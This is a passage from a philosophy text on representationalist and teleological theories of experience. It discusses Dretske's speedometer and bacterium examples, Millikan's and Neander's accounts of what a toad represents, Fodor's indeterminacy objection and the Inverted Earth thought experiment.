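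Martinez suggested that Cutter and Tye could repair their account by counting conditions as optimal only if they are of the sort that helps to explain why selection favoured F. In those conditions, the lesion is slightly harmful. Pautz replied that whether F occurs because of the harm depends on what would happen if the harm were different, whether or not that imagined case is optimal. Pautz also argued that some protection is better than none when bacteria are present, so F still benefits the man and the repair does not clearly exclude his case. Martinez conceded the point.

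Martinez's own objection concerns a patient, Fred, who has taken morphine. Fred can still feel where his injury is and what it is like, but it hardly bothers him. Cutter and Tye have to say that his experience is right about the injury but wrong about how bad it is. Martinez thinks this requires conditions to be optimal for one part of the experience and not for the other. He doubts this is possible, because injuries were generally bad for our ancestors in the same conditions in which we evolved to detect them.

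The objection as stated is too strong, because a state can be accurate without occurring in optimal conditions, just as a stopped clock can show the right time. Morphine may take Fred out of optimal conditions altogether, and he may still be right about his injury. But this answer requires two states with separate contents, one for the injury and one for its badness. If Fred's experience is a single state that represents a serious injury as hardly bad at all, it might never occur in optimal conditions, and it is then unclear what content the definition gives it. Cutter and Tye could build its content out of simpler contents, but according to Martinez they reject the version of this idea that relies on concepts.

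Gray agrees that pains represent something as bad for us, but he doesn't think this explains why they feel awful. Being apt to cause harm is only a tendency, and it depends on how a stimulus is related to a particular kind of body. It is hard to see how representing such a tendency could amount to the awfulness of a burn. Gray therefore keeps the definition as an account of what pains represent, but gives up trying to reduce how they feel to what they represent. He treats the awfulness as a property of the experience itself, which motivates us to get rid of whatever is causing the pain. If he is right, even a perfect account of optimal conditions wouldn't give Tye the reduction of pain he wanted.

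### What selection leaves for covariation to do

Selection provides a way out of the circle. We can describe the light in which our ancestors lived, and say which of their traits helped them to reproduce, without saying what any of their experiences represented, so step 3 of the objection is false. Tye can exclude dusk by saying that selection favoured cones for responding differently to surfaces of different colours, since a thing can respond to a surface without representing it. The circle would return if he said that selection favoured cones for *representing* colours.

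But by then he has already mentioned colour in saying what the cones are for. If we know that selection favoured a state because it responded to red, it adds little to say that the state would respond to red in the conditions for which selection favoured it.

Covariation determines more of an experience's content when functions are less specific, as with the woman whose mutation lets her see an extra shade of orange. Selection makes daylight the optimal condition for her, but which shade her new state represents depends only on what causes that state in daylight.

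This division of labour breaks down for pain. Cutter and Tye accept the same definition as Gray, who uses their account of optimal conditions. They could all agree about when nociceptors fire and still disagree about whether the pain in a burnt arm is accurate. More measurements of what pain covaries with would not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on whether selection favoured pain for warning animals of harm, for making them look after their injuries, or for both. Anyone who knew why selection favoured pain could say what it represents without first working out which conditions are optimal. Dretske took this more direct approach.

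## A speedometer and a sense organ: Dretske's account of indicator functions

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske says that a system represents a property, F, if and only if it has the function of indicating F in a certain range of objects. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, gives the example of an old-fashioned thermometer, which represents temperature because it has the function of indicating temperature. It does this through its different states, with each height of the mercury corresponding to one temperature.

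### Indicating and having the function of indicating

To indicate something is to carry information about it. According to Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A signal that makes it 99 per cent likely that a kettle is boiling therefore doesn't carry the information that it is boiling.

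It follows that there is no false information. If a thermometer shows 20 degrees in a room at 15 degrees, it does not carry the information that the room is at 20, because the room is not at 20. Indication alone therefore cannot account for error.

A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, Dretske (1984) notes that a ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is pressing the button, and therefore that someone is at the door. McIntyre adds that a long run of thermometer readings below zero may indicate that sweater sales will rise, but nobody would say that the thermometer represents sweater sales.

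Adding function solves both problems. People make thermometers to indicate temperature, not sweater sales, so a thermometer represents only temperature. And a thing can keep a function it fails to perform, as a damaged pineal gland does. When the thermometer reads 20 degrees in the colder room, the mercury is at the height that has the function of indicating 20 degrees. It doesn't indicate that temperature, so the thermometer misrepresents the temperature of the room.

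Failing to perform a function is different from not being in use. In a note to *Experience as Representation*, Dretske describes an instrument that reads 0 when the true value is 5. The instrument misrepresents the value if it is on, but represents nothing if it is off.

### Sixty on the dial

Speedometers are among Dretske's standard examples. Suppose a car has tyres 60 centimetres in diameter and a speedometer that works by counting the turns of an axle. Each turn moves the car about 1.885 metres. At 60 kilometres per hour the car covers 1,000 metres a minute, so the axle turns about 530 times a minute. The maker prints "60" where the pointer settles at that rate.

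The owner then fits tyres 66 centimetres in diameter, which move the car about 2.07 metres with each turn. At 530 axle turns a minute, the speedometer still reads 60, but the car is now doing 66. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *I Changed My Tires; Was I Too Speedy?* gives the actual speed as the reading multiplied by the new diameter and divided by the original one, which here is 60 × 66 ÷ 60 = 66.

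The speedometer is not broken. With the new tyres, its pointer stands at 60 when and only when the car is doing 66, so the pointer's position still carries exact information about the speed. On Dretske's definition, this position still represents 60, because that is the speed it has the function of indicating, and so the reading is wrong by 6 kilometres per hour. If the position represented whatever speed it currently tracked, it would represent 66 and be right.

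The pointer's position also carries information about how fast the axle is turning, and changing the tyres doesn't affect this. If a state represented whatever it tracked most dependably, the speedometer would represent the axle's rotation, and its reading would still be correct after the change. But the maker put it on the dashboard so that drivers would know how fast they were going, so under Dretske's definition it represents the car's speed. The definition therefore answers the distality problem, at least for speedometers.

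Suppose a mechanic now replaces the dial with one that has "66" where "60" used to be. The pointer is in the same place and the car is going at the same speed, but the reading is now correct. The mechanic has changed what that position has the function of indicating.

A speedometer's function determines which property it represents, but not which car it represents as having that property. McIntyre explains that which car it represents depends on where someone has installed it. If someone turned its cable by hand on a workbench, it could represent a speed of 60 without representing any car. Dretske treats hallucinations the same way, and he agrees with Tye that the content of experience includes no particular object.

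### Functions that nobody assigned

A speedometer has its function only because of what people intend and how they use it. Dretske calls such functions conventional. They can't explain the content of experience, since they depend on intentions, which already have content. Presumably, nobody gave the events in our brains their meaning either. Experience therefore requires *natural* functions, which don't depend on anyone's purposes.

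According to McIntyre, Dretske thinks that a system acquires a natural function of indicating a property when three conditions hold. Indicating the property must be useful to the system. The system must be able to use the information in responding to its surroundings. Evolution must have selected the system for indicating the property, though Dretske also allows learning to produce natural functions. A thermometer fails the first condition, because indicating the temperature is useful to us but not to the thermometer.

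Selection for indicating a property could be recent or ancient. Seager (1997), in *Fred Dretske, Naturalizing the Mind*, notes that Dretske leaned towards Peter Godfrey-Smith's account, which makes a function depend on recent selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of emu wings, which no longer have the function of flight, although natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of emus' ancestors for flying.

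On this account, if everyone moved into sodium-lit shelters, Y, the state that lemons cause in daylight, would not come to represent *pale* just because pale things now usually caused it. That seems right. But if selection stopped maintaining colour vision for telling colours apart, Y would eventually lose its old function, even in people whose brains were just like ours. Lemons could then look different to them. Dretske accepts this kind of consequence, and even holds that one of two physically indistinguishable brains could have experiences while the other, with a different history, had none.

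### A dial without numbers

Dretske also distinguishes a state's *systemic* functions, which come from the design of its system, from functions it acquires through learning. Fernández (2001) explains that, on the account in *Naturalizing the Mind*, a state has a systemic function just by being a state of a system with a certain function. If a speedometer has the function of indicating speed, each position of its pointer, even one that no speedometer's pointer has ever reached, has the function of indicating some speed.

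This helps Dretske account for the woman whose mutation lets her see an extra shade of orange. If her new state fits between the states for two neighbouring shades, he can say that it has the systemic function of indicating the shade between them. Seager points out that functions can be extended this way only if the represented properties form an ordered family, as speeds do, and he doubts that all the qualities we experience do. Colours plausibly do, but smells may not, since it is hard to say which smell lies between those of coffee and petrol.

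In *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Skokowski uses a speedometer with no numbers on it to explain what learning adds. The pointer's position varies with the car's speed, so it already represents speed systemically, but a driver can't do much with it. Numbers let her use the same information to guide her driving. Learning calibrates our senses in a similar way. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult looking from the same place. The adult also believes it is a tree, because she has learned to use such experiences to recognise trees.

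In Dretske's theory, experiences are states that represent systemically, while beliefs and other thoughts get their content from learning. Part of his case is that experience doesn't require concepts. Birds, bees and infants see things move without having the concept of movement, and five fingers look different from four even to a child who can't count. Most people can experience hundreds of colours but have concepts for only a few dozen. If experience got its content from learning to classify things, it would be hard to see how anyone could experience more than she had learned to classify.

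Beliefs, on the other hand, are often about things our ancestors never encountered, such as speedometers, so evolution can't have given anyone a state with the function of indicating them. By 1983, in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, Dretske was already describing beliefs as structures, presumably in the brain, that acquire an information-carrying role through learning. The two kinds of function also explain why finding out about the lamp changes the woman's belief about the wall but not how it looks to her. R keeps the function that evolution gave it.

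Some systemic representations aren't experiences. For example, some states early in visual processing mark places where the brightness of the image changes sharply. Skokowski points out that we can't learn to base beliefs on these states, and that they don't look any way to us. Dretske therefore counts a systemic representation as an experience only if learning could calibrate it for use in belief. This is his version of Tye's requirement that experiences be poised to affect beliefs.

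The division between evolution and learning is less clear when a sense changes during someone's life. Seager discusses Margie Profet's hypothesis that a pregnant woman's sense of smell becomes much more sensitive and that food aversions in pregnancy protect the fetus from toxins. Seager thinks a theory based on biological function can easily allow for this, because natural selection may favour a sense partly for its ability to alter its precision.

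But if a gauge that distinguished only tens of degrees came to distinguish single degrees, none of its new states would represent exactly what any of its old states did. By the same reasoning, a woman's taste experiences during pregnancy might all differ from those she had before. Seager finds this conclusion rather extreme. Dretske could perhaps reply that the old and new tastes are similar but not identical.

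### Looking at the host

Dretske then identifies the qualities of an experience with the properties it represents things as having. He reasons that these qualities are ways things seem to the person having the experience, and that how things seem consists in how the experience represents them. The experience represents them as having the properties that the senses have the systemic function of indicating. As Fernández puts it, the qualities are the properties that things would have if the senses were working correctly.

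Dretske's example is a parasite that attaches to a host only when the host's surface is almost exactly 18°C. When the parasite's sense represents this temperature, the host seems to the parasite to be at 18°C, and that is the quality of its experience. We would therefore learn what the experience is like by examining the host rather than the parasite. If a faulty sense led the parasite to attach to a host at 21°C, the quality would still be 18°C, even though nothing there was at that temperature.

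Nothing in the parasite's nervous system has to be at 18°C for the parasite to represent that temperature. A police radar can represent a car as doing 100 miles per hour while the radar itself is standing still at the side of the road.

One of McIntyre's two objections relies on Berkeley's observation that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. The water has only one temperature, so McIntyre concludes that the two qualities can't both be properties the water is represented as having. This objection seems weak. Two speedometers in the same car can represent different speeds, such as 50 and 60, although the car has only one speed. Similarly, the two hands can represent different temperatures, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

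His other objection is harder to answer. An educated person may know that being at 18°C is a matter of the average energy of molecules, but this doesn't tell her how 18°C feels. Dretske concedes this about temperature, yet he also claims that someone who knows what an electric field of a certain type is knows all there is to know about the quality of a dogfish's experience of it.

Skokowski reports Dretske's defence of this claim, which is that if I see something blue and tell you so while you are in another room, you know the quality of my experience although you can't point to it. But you have presumably seen blue before, and nobody has sensed an electric field as a dogfish does. This is a problem for both Dretske and Tye.

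### Red lamps and dusk

When the woman looks at the white wall under the red lamp, R fails to perform its function of indicating red, so Dretske agrees with Tye that her experience is an error. Seager notes that Dretske and Tye arrived at their theories independently, but calls the theories "extremely similar" in very many respects.

The two accounts also agree that conditions matter. The speedometer reliably indicated speed only as long as the tyres had their original diameter, and R can indicate red only where there are no misleading lamps. But on Dretske's account, R doesn't have to indicate red in any particular conditions today, as long as its forerunners did so when selection favoured them for it.

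This makes vision at dusk easier for Dretske to explain than for Tye, who has to consider the cones separately from the rest of the visual system. Dretske can say that at dusk the cones have too little light to work and are like an instrument that is switched off, but R still has the function of indicating red.

Dretske has more trouble with the content *red, or white under red light*. R carries the information that the wall has this disjunctive property even in the lamp-lit room. In the daylight in which our ancestors lived, R's forerunners carried that information whenever they carried the information that something was red, and either piece of information would have led an animal to the same fruit. Tye excludes the disjunction by arguing that disjunctions cause nothing. Dretske has to say that selection favoured R for indicating red and not the disjunction. We can ask the maker of a speedometer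 what its pointer is for, but R has no maker to ask, and Dretske saw that a similar question arises for a marine bacterium that steers by magnetism.

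## The toad and the worm: Millikan's account and the indeterminacy of function

Dretske's bacterium lives in the sea and can't survive in water with much oxygen. It contains tiny magnets (magnetosomes) that align its body with the Earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. In the Northern Hemisphere the field slopes downwards to the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down towards the mud, where there is little or no oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet near the water, the bacterium may swim up into oxygen-rich water and die.

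According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be one. But it is a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of safe water. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly, and the bacterium dies without misrepresenting anything. Selection could have favoured the magnets for either function, because they indicate safe water *by* indicating magnetic north. Dretske concluded in 1986 that his theory, as it then stood, couldn't count the case as a clear error.

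### What the magnets do

Real magnetic bacteria can sense oxygen, but the example assumes that the bacterium has only its magnets to guide it to safe water. Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, studied a species that gathers where the water contains 2 to 4 micromoles of oxygen per litre, compared with 216 at the surface. Its magnets align it with the magnetic field, and its response to oxygen largely guides where it goes.

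They grew these bacteria for at least ten generations in a magnetic field that pointed as it does in either the Northern or the Southern Hemisphere. They then put the cells in thin glass tubes with air at one end, where the cells gathered in a band at their preferred depth. When the field in the tube pointed the opposite way to the one the cells had grown in, the band was 70 to 75 per cent weaker at its peak. So the field does affect whether a cell reaches its preferred depth. But mutants without magnets formed bands about as strong as those of cells tested in a field that matched the one they had grown in.

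Dretske's example also overstates how clear it is that the magnets are there to lead the bacteria downwards. In *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere*, Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards (2006) describe a type of bacterium they found in a Massachusetts pond. When exposed to a lot of oxygen, over 90 per cent of these bacteria swam towards magnetic south, which on the usual explanation should have taken them up towards the surface. North-seeking bacteria lived in the same water, and the researchers concluded that biologists needed a new account of what the magnets are good for.

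These findings weaken the example but don't remove the problem. If any part of the bacterium has the function of indicating oxygen, its oxygen sensor is a better candidate than its magnets, which may only keep it on a straight line while it searches. Still, cells do better when their response to the field takes them to the right water, and that response shifts within a few generations to suit the field. Even if biologists established that selection favoured the magnets because they guide cells to the right water, we could still ask whether the magnets indicate the field or the water, because both descriptions would fit the same history of selection.

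### Near causes and distant ones

This is a version of the distality problem. R, the state that red things cause in a woman with ordinary colour vision, carries information about the tomato by carrying information about the light that reaches her eyes. If selection favoured R for carrying information about the tomato, it also favoured R for carrying information about the light. The maker's intentions determined what the speedometer has the function of indicating, but evolution has no intentions that could do the same for R.

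Even if the bacterium could also find safe water by swimming away from light, its inner state might have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dimmer light*, and still not represent anything about oxygen. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, since there is then no complete list of nearby signs for its state to represent instead. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of signs a creature has learned to use is always finite. Dretske could add the signs it might have learned, but Loewer wasn't sure that this would work.

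The learning requirement fits colour experience badly in any case. The woman can learn to tell from a label that a tin contains red paint, but this gives her a belief, and no amount of practice will make the label put her into R. If representing a surface's colour required an open-ended set of routes to it, R would never represent any surface's colour. Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement for content in general by 1988, and his 1995 theory derives the content of experience from evolution. He therefore still needed a reason to say that R represents the tomato and not the light. Millikan and Karen Neander each offered one, and philosophers usually compare their answers by asking what a frog or toad represents when it sees its prey.

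### Twenty toads and a black stripe

The common toad turns towards small moving things, follows them and snaps at them. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, looked for the nerve cells that distinguish prey from other moving objects. They moved a black square with sides of 2.5 millimetres across a white background, 7 centimetres from the toad's eye. Then they made it 2, 4, 8 or 10 times as long. When they lengthened it along its direction of movement, it resembled a crawling worm. When they lengthened it at right angles to that direction, it was an "antiworm", like a worm standing on end and sliding sideways.

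The researchers counted how many times a minute each of 20 toads turned towards each stripe. The toads preferred worms to antiworms of the same size, and turned less often the longer the antiworm was. The researchers measured this preference as D = (W − A) ÷ (W + A), where W and A are the average responses to a stripe as a worm and as an antiworm. For example, if toads turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and 10 times towards the antiworm, D would be 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. If they responded only to the worm, D would be 1.

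The researchers then recorded from six classes of cells in the retina and brain, and checked how closely each class's firing rate followed the toads' behaviour as the stripes got longer. With worms the correlation was 0.9 for all six classes, so worms alone couldn't show which cells mattered. With antiworms it was 0.2 for one class in the thalamus, 0.8 for the best class in the retina, and highest, at 0.9, for a class called T5(2) in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. They recorded from 18 T5(2) cells. These also responded moderately to squares, so they weren't strictly worm detectors, and Ewert and colleagues found no cells that responded only to one shape.

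Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes later recordings from freely moving toads. When a worm-like stripe appeared, a T5(2) cell fired rapidly just before the toad turned or snapped. When the same stripe appeared as an antiworm, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed motionless. Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains these cells made toads behave as if prey were present. After damage to a nearby region that normally inhibits the cells, neither the cells nor the toads responded differently to worms and antiworms.

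Toads prefer worm-like objects as soon as they stop being tadpoles, before they have caught any prey. So if their response involves a representation, its basic content can hardly come from learning, contrary to Dretske's 1986 requirement.

Let T be the state in which these cells fire strongly. A strip of black card puts a toad into T, and so does a distasteful red earthworm that isn't toad prey, as Collier (2018) points out in *Seeing Past Causes*. Millikan's account implies that the toad is wrong about the card, while Neander's implies that it isn't.

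### Millikan: what T has to match

Millikan set out her theory in a book of 1984 and, more briefly, in "Biosemantics" (1989). Her central idea is that a representation always stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which uses it, and that selection or learning has adapted the two to each other. When a beaver smacks the water with its tail, the beaver is the producer of the signal. The consumers are the other beavers, which dive. Within one animal, the producer and consumer are usually parts of its body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the theory to a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, and the same steps give T its content:

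1. The toad's visual system produces T, and its prey-catching system, which moves the body and tongue, consumes it.
2. The prey-catching system has the function of feeding the toad, because earlier prey-catching systems survived and spread by feeding toads.
3. When those earlier systems succeeded in feeding a toad in response to T, there was food where the toad snapped, and this helps to explain why they succeeded.
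4. So T represents that there is food there.

On this account, the toad's response to the black card is a mistake, because the toad is in the state that is supposed to match food, and the card isn't food.

Step 3 depends on what explained past successes, however rare they were. Millikan uses "Normally", with a capital N, for the way consumers performed their functions on the occasions that led to their survival. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give one reason she couldn't rely on what is statistically normal: a red face can be a sign of sunburn, exertion or overheating, and all of these are common. Even if most splashes were false alarms, a splash could still mean danger, provided diving had saved enough beavers when the danger was real. Dretske, by contrast, requires a state to have indicated its content reliably, at least in certain background conditions,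 so he has to say what those conditions are.

An accidental success doesn't affect content either. Bees dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. The angle of the dance gives the direction, and its length gives the distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a hypothetical bee that follows a mistaken dance and happens to find nectar on the way. The dance was still wrong, because this isn't how dances helped bees in the past. The example also shows how a signal that no bee has used before can have content, because the rule that connects angles and lengths with places applies to every possible dance. Similarly, a speedometer's design gives a meaning to positions its pointer has never reached.

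Millikan also has an answer to the distality problem. Toads succeeded in the past because there was something to eat, and neither a retinal image nor the light from a worm could feed them. She can likewise say that the bacterium's magnets represent the direction of water with little oxygen, because they had to point that way for swimming to keep the bacterium alive.

This is persuasive, but it may admit too many conditions. No toad could have caught a worm that reflected no light into its eyes, so the light also helps to explain past successes, as do gravity and oxygen. Millikan's defenders can exclude gravity and oxygen, which were there whether or not T occurred, by arguing that only conditions specific to T should count. But this doesn't exclude the light, which normally arrives just when T occurs. Millikan would have to say that the light explains how T came to match the food, while the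 food explains why it was useful for T to match anything. That seems right to me as an account of eating, though it makes the answer depend on a fairly fine judgement about explanation.

A worm doesn't help a toad if it carries a fatal disease or has a crow standing next to it. Neander objected that T should then represent *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replied that T could have this content only if the visual system had the function of producing states that matched it, which would require signals at the eye that carry information about infections and crows, and there are none. But a toad's eye doesn't receive much information about nutrition either, beyond the fact that things of a certain shape are often nutritious. Millikan could say that this is enough for *food*, but she would then have to explain why a rough correlation with food is enough while a slightly rougher one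 with *uninfected food* isn't.

### Neander: what the visual system responds to

Neander starts with the producer. In her view, a sensory system can have the function of *responding* to something, which means that selection favoured the system because that thing caused it to enter a certain state. The state represents the thing that is supposed to cause it.

A toad's visual system goes into state T in response to things that are small, moving, and elongated in the direction of movement. Selection favoured this response because such things were often good to eat. But it can't have favoured the system for responding to nutrition, because nutrition never had any effect on the toad's eyes. A worm that looked the same but had no nutritional value would also have produced T. So T represents something *small, elongated and moving*, and a toad that turns towards the black card represents it correctly,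 even though the card isn't food.

The toad can still make mistakes on this account. After damage to the thalamus, a frog or toad may try to catch an experimenter's hand, which isn't small or worm-like. Likewise, R has the content *red* if selection favoured the visual system for going into R in response to red things, and R then misrepresents the white wall under the red lamp.

This definition would let T represent the light from the worm, since the visual system responds to the light as well. Neander therefore adds a second clause for cases where selection favoured a system for responding to both a near cause and a distant one. The content is the cause that the system responded to by means of responding to the other. Toads responded to worms by means of responding to the light, so the worm, the distant cause, is the content.

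This provides the reason missing from Tye's definition in the tomato case, where covariation alone couldn't exclude N, the brain signal that always comes just before R. Neander can exclude N because the visual system responds to it as a means of responding to red surfaces. Some philosophers doubt whether the second clause is consistent with the rest of her theory, and Peter Schulte argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. But the clause at least explains why distance should matter, which a bare rule to choose the most distant cause does not.

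The second clause doesn't make the bacterium's magnets represent oxygen, because it only determines which of a representation's causes is its content, and a lack of oxygen in the mud doesn't cause the magnets to point anywhere. On Neander's account, if the magnets represent anything, they represent something magnetic.

### Fodor's objection

Fodor argued that no appeal to selection could settle what such an animal represents. Suppose, to simplify, that where toads evolved, all small, elongated, moving things were food and all food was small, elongated and moving. Snapping at food then helped toads exactly as much as snapping at small, elongated, moving things, since these were the same things. We can therefore describe T's function either way. If T's content depends on which description we choose, the theory hasn't explained content in physical terms, because choosing a description already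 involves thoughts with content.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. It favoured hearts *for* pumping and not for thumping, although the two always went together. Likewise, one of two features that always go together may have benefited toads while the other did not.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't settle the choice between food and shape, because the worm's shape caused T and its nutrients kept the toad alive. This kind of history is common. In one of Neander's examples, selection favours a change in antelopes' haemoglobin because it helps them take up oxygen, which lets them graze higher up, where the grass is better. All of these effects helped preserve the change, so all of them seem to be part of its function.

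A theory that assigns a single content has to specify which part of such a history matters. Millikan selects the condition that made the consumer successful, and Neander selects the cause to which the producer responded. Both theories give a fairly definite answer even if food and worm-like things always go together. Fodor's objection therefore works against the bare claim that content depends on function, but much less well against either of these theories. We can't determine from the history of selection which of the two is right.

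The same goes for the content that caused trouble for both Tye and Dretske, *red, or white under red light*. Neander can exclude it because our ancestors never met white things under red lamps, so responding to them can't have helped. If they had met an unripe white fruit under a red lamp, it would have put them into R and done them no good, which suggests that the red mattered and not the disjunction. But a red, unripe fruit would have done them no good either. So if we look for the property that made R useful, we exclude the disjunction but end up with *ripe* instead of *red*. A representationalist who wants R to represent a colour therefore has a reason to prefer Neander's approach here.

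Fodor later raised a harder version of the problem, using properties that necessarily occur together. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so selection could never have favoured a response to one property without the other, yet we can think of them separately. One reply is that if the two have exactly the same effects, they are the same property, and only our ways of thinking about it differ. Whether or not this reply works for thought, the case is less of a problem for experience, since a triangle doesn't look different to someone counting its angles.

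Nicholas Agar combines the candidates, so that the frog represents *small, dark, moving food*. Karl Bergman accepts that the content is indeterminate and thinks this is no worse than vagueness. Indeterminacy may be acceptable for a frog's brain state, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that content determines phenomenal character. If there were no fact about whether R represents *red* or *ripe*, there would be no fact about what it is like to see a tomato, beyond what the two contents had in common.

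### How food looks

A toad may have no experiences. On Dretske's and Tye's theories, a state counts as an experience only if it is also available for forming beliefs, and T is connected fairly directly to turning and snapping. The toad still matters to these theories because a theory of content that gives the wrong kind of answer for T might do the same for R.

*Food* seems to be the wrong kind of content for a visual experience. An apple and a plum are both nutritious but look different, so their being nutritious can't give either experience its visual character. A wax apple can look exactly like a real one. A follower of Millikan could say that the wax apple looks nutritious and that this is an illusion, but it is more natural to say that it looks round and red, which it is, and that we wrongly conclude we could eat it.

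Research on vision supports this description. Neander and Schulte argue that, on mainstream theories, the visual system represents the surface features of objects before it represents anything deeper. If T represents *food* and nothing else, the toad represents the deeper property without first representing any surface features.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises the same difficulty for colour. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's account, B represents the absence of snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly approach it. Pietroski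 thinks that B obviously represents red, and Neander's theory implies that it does.

Millikan accepts that B represents something about snorf, but replies that what a state represents needn't be what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise couldn't represent that there is food in a certain direction, because nutritiousness is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red. This isn't obviously true, since many people get up early to watch a sunrise. But if they are both right about what B represents, a representationalist has to say that what it is like for a kimu to look at a red flower consists in representing that there are no snorf about, even if the kimu has never seen a snorf and wouldn't recognise one. I find this very hard to believe.

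This difficulty arises for someone who combines Millikan's theory of content with representationalism about experience. It isn't an objection to her theory as she offered it. Teleological theories of content try to explain how anything in the brain could be about anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they aren't usually theories of how we are conscious of contents.

The combination is more plausible if content depends on how many uses a representation has. T has one consumer, which does one thing, while R has many, because the woman can use it to pick fruit, notice that somebody is blushing, or find her car. R can't have had to match *ripe* for all these uses to succeed, since cars and faces don't ripen. The only thing the successes clearly have in common is that something was red. (Cars are too recent to have affected natural selection, but Millikan also allows functions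 that come from learning.) On this view, *food* is the right answer for toads because they use T for only one thing. The view doesn't help with the kimu, who also benefit from B in only one way.

Millikan's theory seems to do better with pain. "Bad for the ankle" seemed to fit the pain of a sprain better than any fixed physical intensity, and it is much closer to the kind of content her theory provides, since it has to be true for resting the ankle to do any good. So perhaps neither theory best describes all the senses.

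Perhaps T represents both worm-like shapes and prey. Collier argues that it has the function of covarying with each, and that we need the first content to explain how the toad's visual system works and the second to explain why snapping is appropriate.

Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, gives a useful way to separate the two roles. Some predators instinctively avoid brightly coloured frogs because such frogs are usually poisonous. If harmless mimics replaced the poisonous frogs, the predators would still avoid them but would no longer benefit from doing so. The colour explains the behaviour, and its connection with poison explains why the behaviour succeeds. Similarly, a toad surrounded by strips of card would keep snapping at them and starve.

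We could accept both contents in a theory of animal behaviour, but in a theory of phenomenal character we would still have to say which one makes an experience feel as it does. The case of the apple and the plum suggests that, for vision, it is the content about surfaces.

### What T covaries with

Tye's definition gives roughly the same answer as Neander's. If the optimal conditions are those in which toads' eyes evolved to work, *food* fails the *if*, *only if* and *because* clauses. A worm that lies still is food, but it doesn't produce T. The distasteful earthworm produces T even though it isn't prey. If we could remove a worm's nutrients without changing how it looked or moved, it would still produce T.

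Even if conditions counted as optimal only when snapping in them got the toad fed, the *because* clause would still keep *food* from being the content of T. This restriction excludes the card and the distasteful earthworm, so T would occur only when there was food, but it would still occur because of the worm's shape and movement.

*Small, elongated and moving* fits Tye's account much better, though only with some qualifications. Toads largely stop catching prey in the mating season, and Ewert found that the T5(2) cells of an inattentive toad responded only weakly to a worm-like stripe. Tye therefore has to include the toad's readiness to hunt in the optimal conditions. He also has to account for how the cells' firing rate varies with shape. He could treat each firing rate as a separate state, like the positions of a speedometer's pointer, but only if he holds attention fixed, since an attentive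 toad and a distracted one may respond at different rates to the same worm. Neander's account doesn't need conditions in which T is reliable.

The experiments also help Tye exclude the retinal image. In freely moving toads, the cells in the tectum responded to an object's actual size, while those in the retina responded to how much of the visual field it took up. So no single size of image is present whenever T occurs. However, this doesn't exclude later signals in the brain, and Tye still has nothing like Neander's second clause to exclude them.

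One of Ewert's findings separates covariation from function more clearly. When a black worm-like stripe crosses a white background, toads snap at its front end. When a white stripe crosses a black background, they snap at its back end and usually miss. This is because they aim where the scene is getting darker, which is the front of a black stripe but the back of a white one.

Let L be the state that guides the snap. L occurs because of a darkening edge in a certain place, and if we reverse the contrast, L follows that edge rather than the front of the stripe. On Tye's definition, L therefore seems to represent the darkening edge, so a toad that snaps behind a white worm has represented the edge's position correctly. On Millikan's account, L has to match the place where a snap would catch the prey, so the toad has made a mistake. Neander can agree that this is a mistake, because earlier toads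 responded to the front of their prey by responding to the darkening edge.

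## Inverted Earth: a traveller to a planet where the colours are reversed

Any error a toad makes by snapping behind a white stripe lasts only a moment. In the thought experiment known as Inverted Earth, a person moves to a planet where every colour is reversed and stays there for decades. Philosophers disagree about whether her colour experiences would stay wrong or eventually fit the new colours.

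Everything on Inverted Earth has the colour complementary to that of its counterpart on Earth. The grass is red, the sky is yellow and ripe tomatoes are green. The inhabitants speak a language just like English except that the colour words are swapped, so they call their tomatoes "red" and mean green by it.

### From Harman's story to Block's

Harman introduced the planet in 1982 to support representationalism. Bartlett's *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* explains that Harman imagined an inhabitant who has fully adapted to lenses that invert colours. When this person looks at the planet's sky, the physical basis of the experience is the same as when a normal person on Earth looks at Earth's sky. Harman held that the sky nevertheless looks orange to the inhabitant and blue to the person on Earth, because how things look depends on the role an experience plays in its normal surroundings.

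In 1990 the philosopher Ned Block used the story to argue against Harman. In his version, scientists knock out someone from Earth, put inverting lenses in her eyes and change her skin pigments so that her body still looks normal to her. They then leave her on Inverted Earth in place of her counterpart. Suppose she is the woman with ordinary colour vision. The lenses cancel out the reversal, so a green tomato puts her into R, the state that red tomatoes caused in her at home. She wakes up and notices no difference.

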